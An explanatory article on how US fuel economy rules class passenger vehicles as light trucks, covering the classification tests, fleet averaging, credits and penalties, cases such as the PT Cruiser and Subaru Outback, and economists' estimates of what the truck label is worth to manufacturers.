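# Light-truck classification under US fuel economy rules and the rise of the SUV

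## What do US fuel economy standards require, and what is a light truck?

US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average fuel economy for each manufacturer's new cars and light trucks. Congress created them in 1975, after an oil embargo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, sets one standard for passenger cars and a lower one for light trucks. Light trucks include not only pickups but also minivans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs). In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), its proposal to rewrite the programme, NHTSA classed 68 per cent of the light-duty fleet as trucks and conceded that most of those vehicles are mainly for carrying passengers.

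The lower standard for light trucks gave manufacturers a reason to build family vehicles that count as trucks. It is harder to determine how much this incentive mattered compared with cheap gasoline and buyers' tastes. The question now also interests people with no stake in cars, because legislators have begun to regulate some AI models more strictly than others, based on the computing power used to train them or on what they can do. Light trucks provide about half a century of evidence on how firms respond when rules differ by category.

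### The embargo and the 1975 Act

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. The House committee behind the 1975 legislation estimated that the embargo affected 14 per cent of US petroleum consumption and cost the economy $10 billion to $20 billion in output. The committee's figures, which NHTSA reproduces in *Resetting the Corporate Average Fuel Economy Program*, also show that demand rose despite higher prices. Between June 1973 and June 1974 the price of regular gasoline rose 42 per cent, from 38.8 to 55.1 cents a gallon, while demand rose from 6.8 to 7.0 million barrels a day. One year is a poor test, since most drivers keep the car they have and can do little but drive it less, but the figures gave some support to those who doubted that price alone would save oil.

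New cars averaged 13.6 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1974. According to DieselNet's *USA*, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 aimed to double that to 27.5 mpg by model year 1985. (A model year, or MY, is the year label under which a vehicle is sold, and sales usually begin some months before that calendar year.) The committee wanted standards that the industry could meet without "unduly limiting consumer choice as to capacity and performance", which makes a looser rule for vehicles that haul things easy to understand.

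The Act, as later amended, requires NHTSA to set each standard at the "maximum feasible" level for the year. The agency must weigh what is technically possible, what is economically practicable, the effect of other federal vehicle rules, and the country's need to conserve energy. These criteria leave it wide discretion. In *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026* (2022), NHTSA decided that a fleet average of roughly 49 mpg was feasible for MY 2026. In 2026, after a change of administration, it chose about 34.9 mpg for MY 2031, down from 50.4 mpg under the previous rules, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026).

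The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) derives each model's fuel economy from two laboratory driving cycles, one for the city and one for the highway. NHTSA puts real-world economy 20 to 30 per cent below the CAFE figure, so a car that scores 27.5 mpg for compliance gets roughly 19 to 22 mpg on the road. For more than a decade EPA also ran its own greenhouse gas standards for the same vehicles, until it repealed them in February 2026 with its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. This left CAFE as the federal rule on how much fuel a new car may burn.

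### Fleet averages and the harmonic mean

A CAFE standard applies to a manufacturer's fleet as a whole, not to each vehicle, so a company may sell any number of inefficient vehicles if the rest of the fleet makes up for them. The rules divide a manufacturer's vehicles into up to three fleets, domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks, and each must comply separately. A car counts as domestic if more than 75 per cent of its content comes from the United States, Canada or Mexico. The United Auto Workers union lobbied for the split between domestic and imported cars so that American companies could not comply by importing small cars and building only large ones at home.

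The average is a production-weighted harmonic mean, calculated as the number of vehicles divided by the sum, over all models, of each model's production divided by its mpg.

fleet average = (n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/f₁ + n₂/f₂ + …)

Here n is the number of vehicles of a model and f is its fuel economy. Assuming every vehicle drives the same distance, the formula divides the fleet's total distance by the total fuel it burns.

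If a manufacturer builds 100,000 each of three domestic car models that get 40, 30 and 20 mpg, the ordinary average is 30 mpg. Driving one of each for 12,000 miles would take 300, 400 and 600 gallons. That is 1,300 gallons for 36,000 miles, so the fleet average is 27.7 mpg, which narrowly meets a standard of 27.5. The 20 mpg model lowers the average by more than the 40 mpg model raises it, so engineering money is better spent on the 20 mpg model. A 10 per cent improvement in that car would raise the fleet average to 28.9 mpg, while the same improvement in the 40 mpg car would raise it only to 28.3.

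Next year, sales of the 20 mpg model double to 200,000, while sales of the other two don't change. The company now sells two of these cars for every one of each other model. Together, those four cars use 1,900 gallons to travel 48,000 miles, an average of 25.3 mpg. The fleet misses the standard by 2.2 mpg, although no car has become less efficient. The company can make the popular car more efficient, raise its price, or discount the 40 mpg model until enough people buy it. It can also redesign the popular car to count as a light truck, which removes it from the car average.

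### The two standards since 1985

In the table below, the standards up to MY 2014 come from NHTSA's *Summary of Fuel Economy Performance* (2014), and the last two rows come from *Federal Vehicle Standards* by C2ES, a climate policy organisation. The right-hand column shows how many more gallons a truck exactly at its standard burns over 100 miles than a car exactly at its own.

| Model year | Passenger cars (mpg) | Light trucks (mpg) | Gap (mpg) | Extra fuel for the truck (gallons per 100 miles) |
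|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 1.49 |
| 1990 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 1.36 |
| 1996–2004 | 27.5 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 1.19 |
| 2007 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 5.3 | 0.87 |
| 2010 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 2011 | 30.2 | 24.3 | 5.9 | 0.80 |
| 2014 (projected) | 34.2 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| 2024 (as set in 2022) | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 0.82 |
| 2026 (as set in 2022) | 59.4 | 42.4 | 17.0 | 0.67 |

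The car standard reached 27.5 mpg on schedule, fell to 26.0 for model years 1986 to 1988, and stayed at 27.5 for twenty-one years from model year 1990. Truck standards began in model year 1979, a year after the car standard, at 17.2 mpg for two-wheel-drive models and 15.8 for four-wheel-drive. They rose slowly to 20.7 mpg, then did not change for nine model years, while the SUV became an ordinary family vehicle.

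The advantage of being classified as a truck was never greater than in the 2020s when measured in mpg, but it had more than halved since 1985 when measured in fuel used. The two columns differ because the same gap in mpg represents less fuel at higher mpg. The fuel column is the more relevant one for oil consumption.

Since MY 2011 the standards have been curves that give each vehicle a target based on its size. The table's figures from that year on, unlike the earlier ones, are averages of what the curves required of the vehicles that manufacturers built. Each company has its own required average, which in MY 2013 was 24.7 mpg for Ford's trucks and 29.2 mpg for Subaru's smaller ones. The last two rows are out of date because NHTSA amended the standards for MY 2022 to 2031 in the final version of *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026).

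The programme does not limit the mix of cars and trucks. According to NHTSA, new cars averaged 28.5 mpg in model year 1987 and new trucks 21.7, for a combined average of 26.2. By model year 2004, cars had improved to 29.5 and trucks had slipped slightly to 21.5. Both categories beat their standards in both years, but trucks had grown from 28 per cent of production to 53 per cent, and the combined average had fallen to 24.6.

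### Credits and the penalty

A manufacturer whose fleet beats a standard earns one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon above it. According to NHTSA's description of the statute, the manufacturer can use credits to cover a shortfall up to three years before or five years after the year it earned them. Since MY 2011, it has also been able to transfer credits between its own fleets or sell them to other companies, within limits. Tesla was one seller that benefited greatly. Its cars averaged 277.7 mpg in MY 2013 under the Department of Energy's conversion factor for electricity, against a requirement of 31.4 mpg, so each car earned 2,463 credits.

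A company with a shortfall and no credits to cover it owed a civil penalty. The statute, as quoted in the magazine Reason, set the penalty at $5 for each tenth of a mile per gallon and let the Transportation Department raise it to as much as $10 under certain conditions. Inflation adjustments later took the rate to $14. The penalty applied to every vehicle in the fleet, not just those that lowered the average. The imaginary company above, 2.2 mpg short on 400,000 cars, would have owed 22 × $5 × 400,000, or $44 million, which is $110 per car.

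Sellers of expensive vehicles could afford such penalties. Jaguar Land Rover's light trucks averaged 20.2 mpg in MY 2012, 6.9 mpg below the required 27.1. At the original rate of $5 per tenth of a mpg, the penalty comes to $345 a vehicle before any credits. Some manufacturers preferred to pay, which the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* attributes to the ample profit on less efficient models. Others treated the standard as binding because they did not want to be seen breaking the law.

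Section 40006 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, reset the maximum penalty for missing a standard to $0.00 but otherwise left the statute and its regulations in place, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. NHTSA then told manufacturers that they would owe nothing for any year back to 2022, according to InsideEVs' *The Feds Just Let Carmakers Off The Hook*, which called the standards "effectively dead". That may be premature, since a later Congress could revive them by raising the maximum penalty. Manufacturers still faced penalties when they made their decisions about CAFE before 2025.

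### SUVs, crossovers, minivans and the weight limit

The fuel economy statute has no category for the SUV, a marketing term for tall, roomy passenger vehicles that look somewhat like off-road vehicles. SUVs are built in two quite different ways. The older kind has a body bolted onto a separate steel frame, like a pickup, and often shares its frame with one. The newer kind, the crossover, has a unibody, in which body and frame form a single shell, as in an ordinary car. Many crossovers share most of their structure with a car. A minivan is a boxy family van, usually with three rows of seats and sliding side doors. The station wagon, which served much the same purpose for earlier families, is a car with a long roof and a cargo area behind the seats.

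Whether the programme covers a vehicle depends on its gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR), the maximum the manufacturer allows it to weigh when full of people and cargo. The limit for light trucks was 6,000 pounds at first and rose to 8,500 pounds in 1980. Because the rating includes the load, a vehicle that weighs 6,100 pounds empty and may carry 2,500 pounds has a GVWR of 8,600 pounds, which is over the limit.

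An 8,500-pound limit is a reasonable way to leave out working trucks, and for years few families wanted anything so heavy. Then manufacturers began to sell SUVs built on the frames of their heavy-duty pickups. The Ford Excursion and the Hummer were above the limit, so they were exempt from all fuel economy standards, including the one for trucks, and did not affect their makers' averages. In MY 1999, before the Excursion arrived, more than 500,000 vehicles of all types were already over the limit. From MY 2011, NHTSA extended the standards to "medium-duty passenger vehicles", which are large SUVs and passenger vans with a GVWR of up to 10,000 pounds. Pickups and cargo vans above 8,500 pounds stayed out of the light-truck standards. NHTSA's *Draft Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) gives both limits.

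Below the weight limit, the standard a vehicle must meet depends on whether it is a passenger car or a light truck. A passenger automobile is, broadly, one that NHTSA decides is built mainly to carry up to ten people, with an exception for certain vehicles designed for off-road use. A light truck, or "non-passenger automobile", is any other vehicle below the limit that isn't a heavier work truck. The names used to sell vehicles don't affect their classification. A wagon and a crossover can share a platform, engine and number of seats, but the wagon will count against the car standard while the crossover may count as a truck.

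## How does a vehicle built for passengers qualify as a truck?

Light trucks are the leftover category, so a vehicle's classification depends on the exact definition of a passenger automobile. The U.S. Code defines a passenger automobile as one that manufacturers build "primarily" to carry ten people or fewer, and it leaves the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, to determine which vehicles fit that description. It excludes certain automobiles capable of off-highway operation. To be excluded, a vehicle must have a significant feature, other than four-wheel drive, designed for off-highway use, and it must also have either four-wheel drive or a GVWR above 6,000 pounds.

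A vehicle is exempt from the car standard if it is designed to carry more than ten people, is designed mainly for something other than carrying people, or is capable of off-road driving. Congress wrote the off-road exception without regard to the vehicle's purpose, so an off-road vehicle that only ever carries four people is still a truck.

The statute left NHTSA to decide what "primarily" means and which features show off-road ability. The agency set out its tests in *Non-passenger automobile*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. NHTSA signed a rule amending them in September 2026, but the older tests applied throughout the SUV's rise and remain in effect through model year 2027. A vehicle that passes any one of the older tests is a light truck.

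| Test | What the vehicle must do or have | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Carry more than 10 people | Large passenger van |
| Living quarters | Provide temporary living quarters | Camper van |
| Open bed | Carry property on an open bed | Pickup |
| Cargo volume | Have more cargo volume than passenger volume when first sold | Cargo van |
| Third row | Have at least three rows of seats as standard, which stow or come out to leave a flat floor to the rear | Minivan, three-row crossover |
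| Off-highway | Have four-wheel drive or a GVWR over 6,000 pounds, and meet four of five clearance measures | Jeep Wrangler, two-row crossover with all-wheel drive |

Most of these tests cover vehicles that anybody would call a truck or a van. If a vehicle comes with a second-row seat, the cargo-volume test counts its cargo space with that seat in place, so a manufacturer can't increase the total by calling the seat optional.

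Under the third-row test, oddly, extra passenger seats make a vehicle a truck if they fold flat. A two-row crossover that fails every other test becomes a truck if its maker adds a folding third row as standard equipment. Many family vehicles depend on this test for their truck status. When NHTSA proposed dropping it in December 2025, S&P Global, a market analysis company, expected minivans and probably most three-row crossovers to become passenger cars unless they met another test. It thought towing and carrying capacity was unlikely to keep the Ford Explorer, Hyundai Palisade and Toyota Grand Highlander classified as trucks.

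### Why NHTSA counted passenger vans as trucks

The third-row test descends from a decision about vans that NHTSA made in 1977, in its first regulation on the two categories. Before sorting vehicles, the agency had to decide what "primarily" meant, and it recounted its reasoning in its 2025 proposal. If the word meant "substantially", almost every automobile, including pickups, would be a passenger automobile, because carrying people is one of its substantial purposes. The truck category would then have been nearly empty, which Congress clearly had not intended. NHTSA therefore read "primarily" as "chiefly" or "predominantly". It concluded that Congress meant "passenger automobile" to cover only the vehicles that people traditionally regarded as passenger cars, whose body style and other major design features reflect the purpose of carrying people.

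NHTSA classified passenger vans as trucks, even though a van with three rows of seats is chiefly for carrying people and would be a car if classified by its main purpose. In the 1970s, a passenger van was usually a cargo van to which the manufacturer had added windows and seats, and buyers could choose either version. NHTSA treated the passenger version as a truck because its seats came out to leave a flat floor and because it had "the same chassis, springs, and suspension system as a cargo van". The agency said explicitly that the convertible seats were not enough by themselves.

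The regulation included only part of this reasoning. It required seats that an owner could remove with simple tools, such as screwdrivers and wrenches, and a flat floor once they were out. It had no requirement about the chassis or a cargo version. In 1977 this caused no problem, because the vehicles with such seats did derive from cargo vans. The seat test stayed in the regulation, but NHTSA found no vehicle in the present light-duty fleet that derives from a cargo van in the 1977 sense. The agency now considers three rows of seats to be evidence that a vehicle is mainly for people, yet under the test they help a vehicle qualify as a truck.

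NHTSA's safety rules have a separate class, the multipurpose passenger vehicle, for which truck-like construction matters. In a letter about a unibody minivan, NHTSA explained that changing the seats should not affect the vehicle's safety class, because seats are not part of the chassis. It added that the fuel economy class did depend on the seats.

The 1977 regulation's list of physical features let manufacturers know years in advance how a new model would be classified, whereas judging each vehicle by its chief purpose would have invited an argument over every model. The features also worked well enough for the vehicles then on sale, and NHTSA later acknowledged in the notice *Fuel economy standards* that the classes reflected the fleet of that time. The weakness was that any single feature was enough to qualify a vehicle as a truck, so a manufacturer could add one to a vehicle that was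 not built for the purpose the feature was supposed to indicate.

### The PT Cruiser

Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which went on sale in 2000, was close to the limit of what the seat test allowed. It counted as a light truck under CAFE because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat floor. Few buyers can have thought of it as a truck, since it was a small, tall hatchback with front-wheel drive and two rows of seats, closely related to Chrysler's compact Neon.

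The PT Cruiser got better mileage than the 20.7 mpg then required of trucks, so each one sold raised the average for Chrysler's fleet of pickups, minivans and Jeeps. That gave the company more room to sell less efficient models. The PT Cruiser would have helped much less in the car fleet, where the standard was 27.5 mpg.

NHTSA no longer lets vehicles with two rows of seats qualify this way. The removable-seat test applies only to vehicles from before MY 2012. The current version, which overlapped with it from MY 2008 through MY 2011, requires three rows as standard equipment, but the seats can fold or stow instead of coming out. A PT Cruiser built for MY 2012 would have been classified as a car, but Chrysler had dropped the model by then.

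### Five measures of clearance

A two-row crossover can now realistically qualify as a truck only by passing the off-highway test. It meets the first half of the test if it has four-wheel drive or a GVWR above 6,000 pounds. For the second half, NHTSA decided that high ground clearance counts as a "significant feature" under the statute, and that a vehicle has it when it meets at least four of these five minimums.

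| Measure | What it describes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | The steepest slope that the front can meet without scraping | 28 degrees |
| Breakover angle | The sharpest ridge that the vehicle can cross without grounding in the middle | 14 degrees |
| Departure angle | The steepest slope that the rear can leave without scraping | 20 degrees |
| Running clearance | The height of the underside at its lowest point, not counting parts that move with the wheels | 20 cm (7.9 inches) |
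| Axle clearance | The height of the lowest point of the differential, front and rear | 18 cm (7.1 inches) |

The measurements apply to a vehicle at curb weight, without people or luggage, on a level surface and with its tyres at their recommended pressure. Passengers and luggage would lower the body somewhat. Manufacturers tell NHTSA which criteria each of their trucks meets.

NHTSA set the numbers by comparing vehicles driven only on highways with vehicles also driven off-road. Ford and International Harvester, which made an early off-roader called the Scout, told the agency that the five measures would separate the two kinds adequately, and in 1977 they may well have. NHTSA promised to write new criteria if needed.

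Modern crossovers meet one of the five measures, 18 centimetres of clearance under the differentials, almost automatically. The differential is the set of gears that divides power between the left and right wheels. On a solid axle, the traditional off-road design, it sits in a bulge in the middle of the axle, at wheel height, and is often the lowest thing under the vehicle. Crossovers generally have independent suspension, which lets engineers mount the differential higher. NHTSA points out that running clearance is then in effect the only height that matters. A crossover with 20 centimetres under its body will nearly always have 18 under its differentials, so its maker needs to meet only any three of the other four measures.

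### One crossover in two categories

The Kia Seltos is a small crossover that comes with front-wheel or all-wheel drive. Neither version passes any of the tests based on seats or cargo. Both seat five, have no open bed, sleeping quarters or third row, and have more space for people than for cargo when the rear seat is in place.

The all-wheel-drive Seltos qualifies as a light truck under the off-highway test. It meets the first half of the test because NHTSA accepts any drivetrain that can send power to all four wheels. The second half requires a vehicle to meet four of five measures. The Seltos's approach angle is 28.0 degrees, exactly the minimum, but its running clearance is about 18.5 centimetres, which is 1.5 too low. According to NHTSA, it meets the other three.

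The front-wheel-drive version lacks four-wheel drive, so it could pass the first half of the test only with a GVWR above 6,000 pounds. It is far too small for that, so it is a passenger car regardless of its clearances.

The two-wheel-drive and all-wheel-drive versions have the same body and seats. The all-wheel-drive version carries more hardware and tends to burn more fuel, but it gets an easier fuel economy target because it is classified as a light truck. It would be classified as a car if its approach angle were half a degree lower.

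This result depends a good deal on how the rules treat all-wheel drive. Drivers engage traditional four-wheel drive for rough ground, and it often has a set of low gears for crawling. All-wheel drive works automatically and, on most crossovers, mainly helps on wet or snowy roads. The agency decided in 2025 that it could not tell the two apart for regulatory purposes, because both can now have features such as locking differentials, low-range gearing and advanced traction control. That seems a fair description of the technology, but the decision means that a feature many families buy for winter driving satisfies a condition Congress attached to off-road vehicles.

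Larger crossovers can qualify as trucks without four-wheel drive. One that weighs 4,500 pounds empty and can carry up to 1,550 pounds has a GVWR of 6,050 pounds, which is enough to meet the first half of the off-highway test. If it also has a folding third row, it qualifies without the off-highway test.

### The Subaru Outback

Chrysler's PT Cruiser counted as a truck from the start, but the Outback had been a car for years before Subaru changed its measurements to qualify it as a truck. The Outback was a version of the Legacy, Subaru's mid-sized car, with a raised body. It already had all-wheel drive, so it met the first half of the off-highway test and lacked only the clearances.

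In January 2004 The New York Times reported that Subaru was altering the Outback for the coming model year to qualify it as a light truck, largely to avoid the tougher fuel economy and pollution rules for cars. Both the wagon and the ordinary four-door sedan became non-passenger automobiles, while the Legacy, which sat lower, remained a passenger car.

The Outback existed before and after the change, so the adjustment to the legal minimums is visible in a single model. This is unusually direct evidence of what the rules can do to a design. Other tall crossovers might have been tall anyway, since many buyers like to sit high. But the example covers only one model from one small manufacturer, so it does not show how common the practice was.

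### The model year 2024 fleet

For its 2025 proposal, NHTSA examined the entire model year 2024 fleet. It started with the reports that manufacturers file midway through the model year. These reports are incomplete because a manufacturer only has to show that a vehicle passes one test, so a company that reports a folding third row may not report clearances. NHTSA's staff therefore used owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets to record every criterion each model met and check every way it could have qualified.

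They then picked out the vehicles that satisfied the first half of the off-highway test and met exactly four of the five clearance measures. This group leaves out vehicles that meet all five, and NHTSA mentions the Jeep Wrangler, Ford Bronco and Land Rover Defender as examples of vehicles with the high approach angle that serious off-road use calls for. In the group that had failed one measure, the failure was almost always the same:

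- 98.9 per cent had an approach angle below the required 28 degrees.
- The other 1.1 per cent were all Kia Seltos, which failed on running clearance.
- 66.2 per cent had an approach angle below 20 degrees.

The minimum departure angle, measured at the rear of the vehicle, is 20 degrees. Vehicles that failed on approach angle must have met the other four measures, including this one. So about two-thirds of these officially off-road vehicles can leave a steeper slope than they can approach. NHTSA observed in a footnote that they are geometrically more capable off-road in reverse.

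Manufacturers give up a high approach angle because it lowers fuel economy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes the approach angle as the angle between the ground and a line that touches both the front tyre and the underside of the vehicle ahead of that tyre. A shorter or higher nose increases the angle. Suppose a crossover's tyres have a radius of 34 centimetres and the lower edge of its bumper is 85 centimetres ahead of the front axle. That edge would be about 41 centimetres above the road at an approach angle of 28 degrees, 29 centimetres at 20 degrees, and 20 centimetres at 14 degrees, the lowest figure that NHTSA found.

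A nose 41 centimetres off the ground lets a lot of air under the vehicle, where it hits the suspension, exhaust and other parts. A lower nose sends more of the air around the vehicle, which reduces drag and improves fuel economy, especially at highway speeds. The 14-degree nose in the example above is about as low as it can be without failing the running clearance measure. The manufacturer can lower the nose this far and still keep the truck label, recovering some of the fuel economy that a tall body loses.

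NHTSA concluded from this that manufacturers had applied the other clearances "for the sole purpose of placing these vehicles in the non-passenger automobile fleet". By its account, buyers had come to prefer tall vehicles, which could not easily meet a car standard developed around lower ones, so manufacturers used the clearances to avoid that standard.

The data support only a weaker claim. NHTSA had selected vehicles that fail exactly one measure, and approach angle is the measure that conflicts most with a low-drag nose, so nearly all of them might have failed that one even if their engineers had ignored the regulation. Some buyers want clearance for snow or rough tracks and would have paid for it under any rules. The agency was also arguing for stricter tests. Still, a vehicle with the nose of a road car has met a federal definition of off-road capability, which is a fair criticism of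 the definition whatever anyone intended.

Manufacturers' motives are easier to judge when the rules change for existing vehicles. In March 2009 NHTSA reclassified more than a million front-wheel-drive vehicles as passenger cars. According to the agency, some manufacturers responded by discontinuing the front-wheel-drive versions of their models so that more of their sales would remain in the truck fleet. It is hard to see what else they gained, since the front-wheel-drive version is normally cheaper and burns less fuel. However, the agency makes this claim in a footnote that names no models, and manufacturers had other reasons to cut versions in 2009, when the industry was in its worst slump for decades.

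## What does the truck label save a manufacturer?

A company near its fleet-average limit must offset each inefficient car it sells, for example by discounting small cars or using a more expensive transmission. Each inefficient car therefore carries a hidden cost, even though the rules put no price on individual vehicles. For many family vehicles, the truck label turns that cost into a hidden subsidy. The amount depends on the company and the price of gasoline, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

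### A charge below the standard, a subsidy above it

Rearranging the harmonic mean turns the standard into a running total. A fleet complies if

n₁ × (1/S − 1/f₁) + n₂ × (1/S − 1/f₂) + … ≥ 0

where S is the standard and, as before, n is the number of vehicles of a model and f is its fuel economy. Dividing 1 by a figure in mpg gives gallons per mile, so each bracket is the fuel that the standard allows per mile minus the fuel that the model burns. Vehicles above the standard add to the total and vehicles below it subtract from it.

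A company whose total would otherwise be negative has to spend money to bring it up to zero. Economists use the term shadow price for what one more unit of required fuel economy costs the manufacturer. Davis and Knittel (2017), in *Are Fuel Economy Standards Regressive?*, add the constraint to a company's profit calculation. Converted from grams of carbon dioxide to gallons, their result is that the company sells each model at

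price = cost of building one more + λ × (1/f − 1/S)

where λ (lambda) is the shadow price, in dollars for each gallon per mile. This version assumes intense competition, but the last term is the same for a company with some power over its prices. It is a charge on vehicles below the standard and a subsidy for vehicles above it. Nobody collects the charge. It is the profit that the company gives up elsewhere in the fleet to make room for the vehicle.

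From 1996 to 2004, a crossover that got 24 mpg fell short of the 27.5 mpg standard for passenger cars by 1/24 − 1/27.5, or 0.0053 gallons per mile. If it was classified as a light truck, it beat the 20.7 mpg standard by 1/20.7 − 1/24, or 0.0066 gallons per mile. The truck label therefore improved its position relative to the standard by 0.0119 gallons per mile, or about 1,790 gallons over 150,000 miles. The crossover burned 6,250 gallons over that distance under either label.

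Suppose a company builds a million cars and a million light trucks a year, each fleet exactly meets its standard, and 100,000 of the cars are these crossovers. Reclassifying the crossovers as trucks raises the average of the remaining cars to 27.95 mpg and that of the enlarged truck fleet to 20.96 mpg, although no vehicle has changed. *Automobile Fuel Economy Standards* (Anderson, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) explains that a vehicle has this effect when it falls short of the car standard but exceeds the truck standard. It gives the PT Cruiser and Chevrolet's similar HHR as examples of the resulting incentive to redesign cars as trucks.

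The company can then sell more low-mileage vehicles and still meet the standards, and it probably will. The truck fleet could add about 47,000 pickups that get 16 mpg before its average fell back to 20.7 mpg, and the car fleet could add about 58,000 large sedans that get 22 mpg. According to Davis and Knittel, Chrysler used the PT Cruiser this way in the early 2000s, when it was making large profits on its Ram pickups but was constrained by the truck standard.

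### Relabelling, redesign and sales mix

Category shifting means moving design, production or sales into the category with the looser rule. The PT Cruiser, with its removable seats, is about as close as a real vehicle comes to pure relabelling. Pure relabelling costs so little that it is profitable even when the shadow price is low.

Redesigning a vehicle to qualify as a truck costs more. Subaru, for example, planned to raise the Outback sedan's ground clearance by about an inch and a half, according to The New York Times. A taller body usually burns more fuel, but if the change cut the 24 mpg crossover to 23 mpg, the company would still keep 85 per cent of the gain from the new label. If the shadow price were the same in both fleets, the crossover could drop to 18.7 mpg as a truck before it became as much of a burden as it had been as a car.

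Subaru denied that the rules were its main reason for changing the Outback. In a statement published by The Auto Channel (2004), the company said it had completely redesigned the car because customers wanted more SUV-like features, including higher ground clearance and better approach and departure angles. *Go Truck Yourself* (2004), from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, dismissed the changes as small adjustments to exploit a loophole. The two accounts are compatible. Customers may well have wanted a taller wagon, but they are less likely to have cared whether its clearance reached the federal minimum for a light truck.

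A company can also sell more of the vehicles that already count as trucks, without redesigning them. The Honda CR-V comes with two-wheel or all-wheel drive, and according to the Department of Energy's summary of the rules since MY 2011, only the all-wheel-drive version can count as a truck. Davis and Knittel calculate that this version carried an implicit subsidy of $380 in MY 2012, which gave Honda a reason to promote it or price it closer to the two-wheel-drive version. Because the vehicles themselves don't change, this kind of shift appears only in sales figures, where it is hard to distinguish from a growing taste for all-wheel drive.

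### What one mile per gallon costs

Before companies could trade credits, the truck label was worth nothing under CAFE to a manufacturer that beat both the car and truck standards without trying. Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, puts Toyota and Honda in this group. Honda's cars exceeded the standard by an average of 3.96 mpg from 1990 to 2001. BMW and Mercedes missed the standard every year and paid about $500 million in penalties. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler stayed within 0.2 mpg of the car standard on average, using credits from years when they beat it to cover years when they fell short. These three built most of the country's light trucks and had the most to gain from having a vehicle classified as a truck instead of a car.

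The shadow price of fuel economy standards does not appear in any company's accounts, so economists have to infer it. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used a second loophole to measure it. Flexible-fuel vehicles can burn either gasoline or E85, a blend of 85 per cent ethanol. The rules assumed that these vehicles ran on E85 half the time, though their owners rarely used it, and counted each gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of gasoline. A pickup that gets 20 mpg on gasoline and 15 mpg on E85 would score 100 mpg for the E85 half of its driving and 33 mpg overall.

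Flexible-fuel hardware is cheap, and its cost can be observed. Suppose it adds $150 to the cost of each pickup. A company with a truck average of 20.7 mpg would have to convert about one truck in nine to raise the average by 1 mpg, at a cost of about $17 per truck across the fleet. Flexible-fuel vehicles sold for the same price as ordinary ones, so the manufacturer could not pass this cost on to buyers. A company that used the credit without exhausting it must have had no cheaper way to gain another mile per gallon, and it would not have spent much more on better engines or discounts while the credit was still available. The cost of complying by other means can therefore be inferred from the cost of using the credit.

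Anderson and Sallee use this method to estimate that tightening the standards by 1 mpg would have cost manufacturers $9 to $27 per vehicle. The penalty at the time for falling 1 mpg short of the standards was $55 per vehicle.

Their figure can be converted into a value for the truck label. Removing one 24 mpg crossover from the car fleet helps a company about as much as lowering the standard by 1 mpg for four of its cars. Adding it to the truck fleet helps about as much as the same reduction for nearly three trucks. The label is therefore worth about 6.9 times the shadow price, or $60 to $185 per crossover. On sales of 100,000 a year, that is $6 million to $19 million, which would easily pay for a removable seat or a repositioned bumper, but hardly for developing a new vehicle.

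The estimate is limited to the years before 2011, when gasoline was often expensive and buyers wanted efficient vehicles anyway. The government also capped the credit, which in MY 2014 could add no more than 1.2 mpg to a manufacturer's average, according to Davis and Knittel. By then most manufacturers were close to the cap. If a company is at the cap, researchers can infer only that its other options cost at least as much as the loophole. Jacobsen adds that a company might leave cheap credits unused because of poor internal management, in which case its behaviour would be weak evidence of its costs.

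Jacobsen's own estimate, for 1997 to 2001, when gasoline cost about $1.45 a gallon, is far higher. He reasons that a constrained company will add more to the price of its inefficient models than demand alone would justify, and less to the price of its efficient ones. He used dealers' markups as a proxy for the total markup on each vehicle, removed the part that demand could explain, and measured how the rest varied with a vehicle's distance from the standard. The shadow price was several hundred dollars per car for 1 mpg. It was highest for General Motors' cars, while Ford's were the least constrained of the car fleets.

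As a check, Jacobsen applied the method to companies that the standards did not constrain and found a shadow price of about zero, as expected. He also compared prices over time and found that Ford charged 4.6 per cent more for compact cars in years when it had a spare credit of 1 mpg, presumably because it had less need to boost small-car sales. He found no such pattern among trucks, whose types and relative fuel economy had changed too much over the period for a clean comparison.

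A third source of evidence is the market price that credits acquired once companies could sell them to each other. Davis and Knittel use a price of $35 to $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, or 31 to 36 cents per gallon of gasoline, which other researchers inferred from Tesla's filings and a legal settlement with Hyundai and Kia. At this price, the Chevrolet Silverado, a full-size pickup, earned an implicit subsidy of $1,312 in MY 2012, while the Nissan Altima, a mid-sized sedan, earned $161. The Silverado's target was looser partly because of its size and partly because it was a truck.

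The table applies each figure to the same 1990s crossover, to put them on one scale.

| Evidence | Period | Shadow price | Value of the truck label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible-fuel credit (Anderson and Sallee) | Years before 2011 | $9–27 per vehicle per mpg | $60–185 |
| Penalty for a shortfall | Late 1990s to 2010s | $55 per vehicle per mpg | About $380 |
| Credit sales (Davis and Knittel) | After 2012 | 31–36 cents per gallon | $560–640 |
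| Markups (Jacobsen) | 1997–2001 | Several hundred dollars per vehicle per mpg | About $2,060, if the price is $300 |

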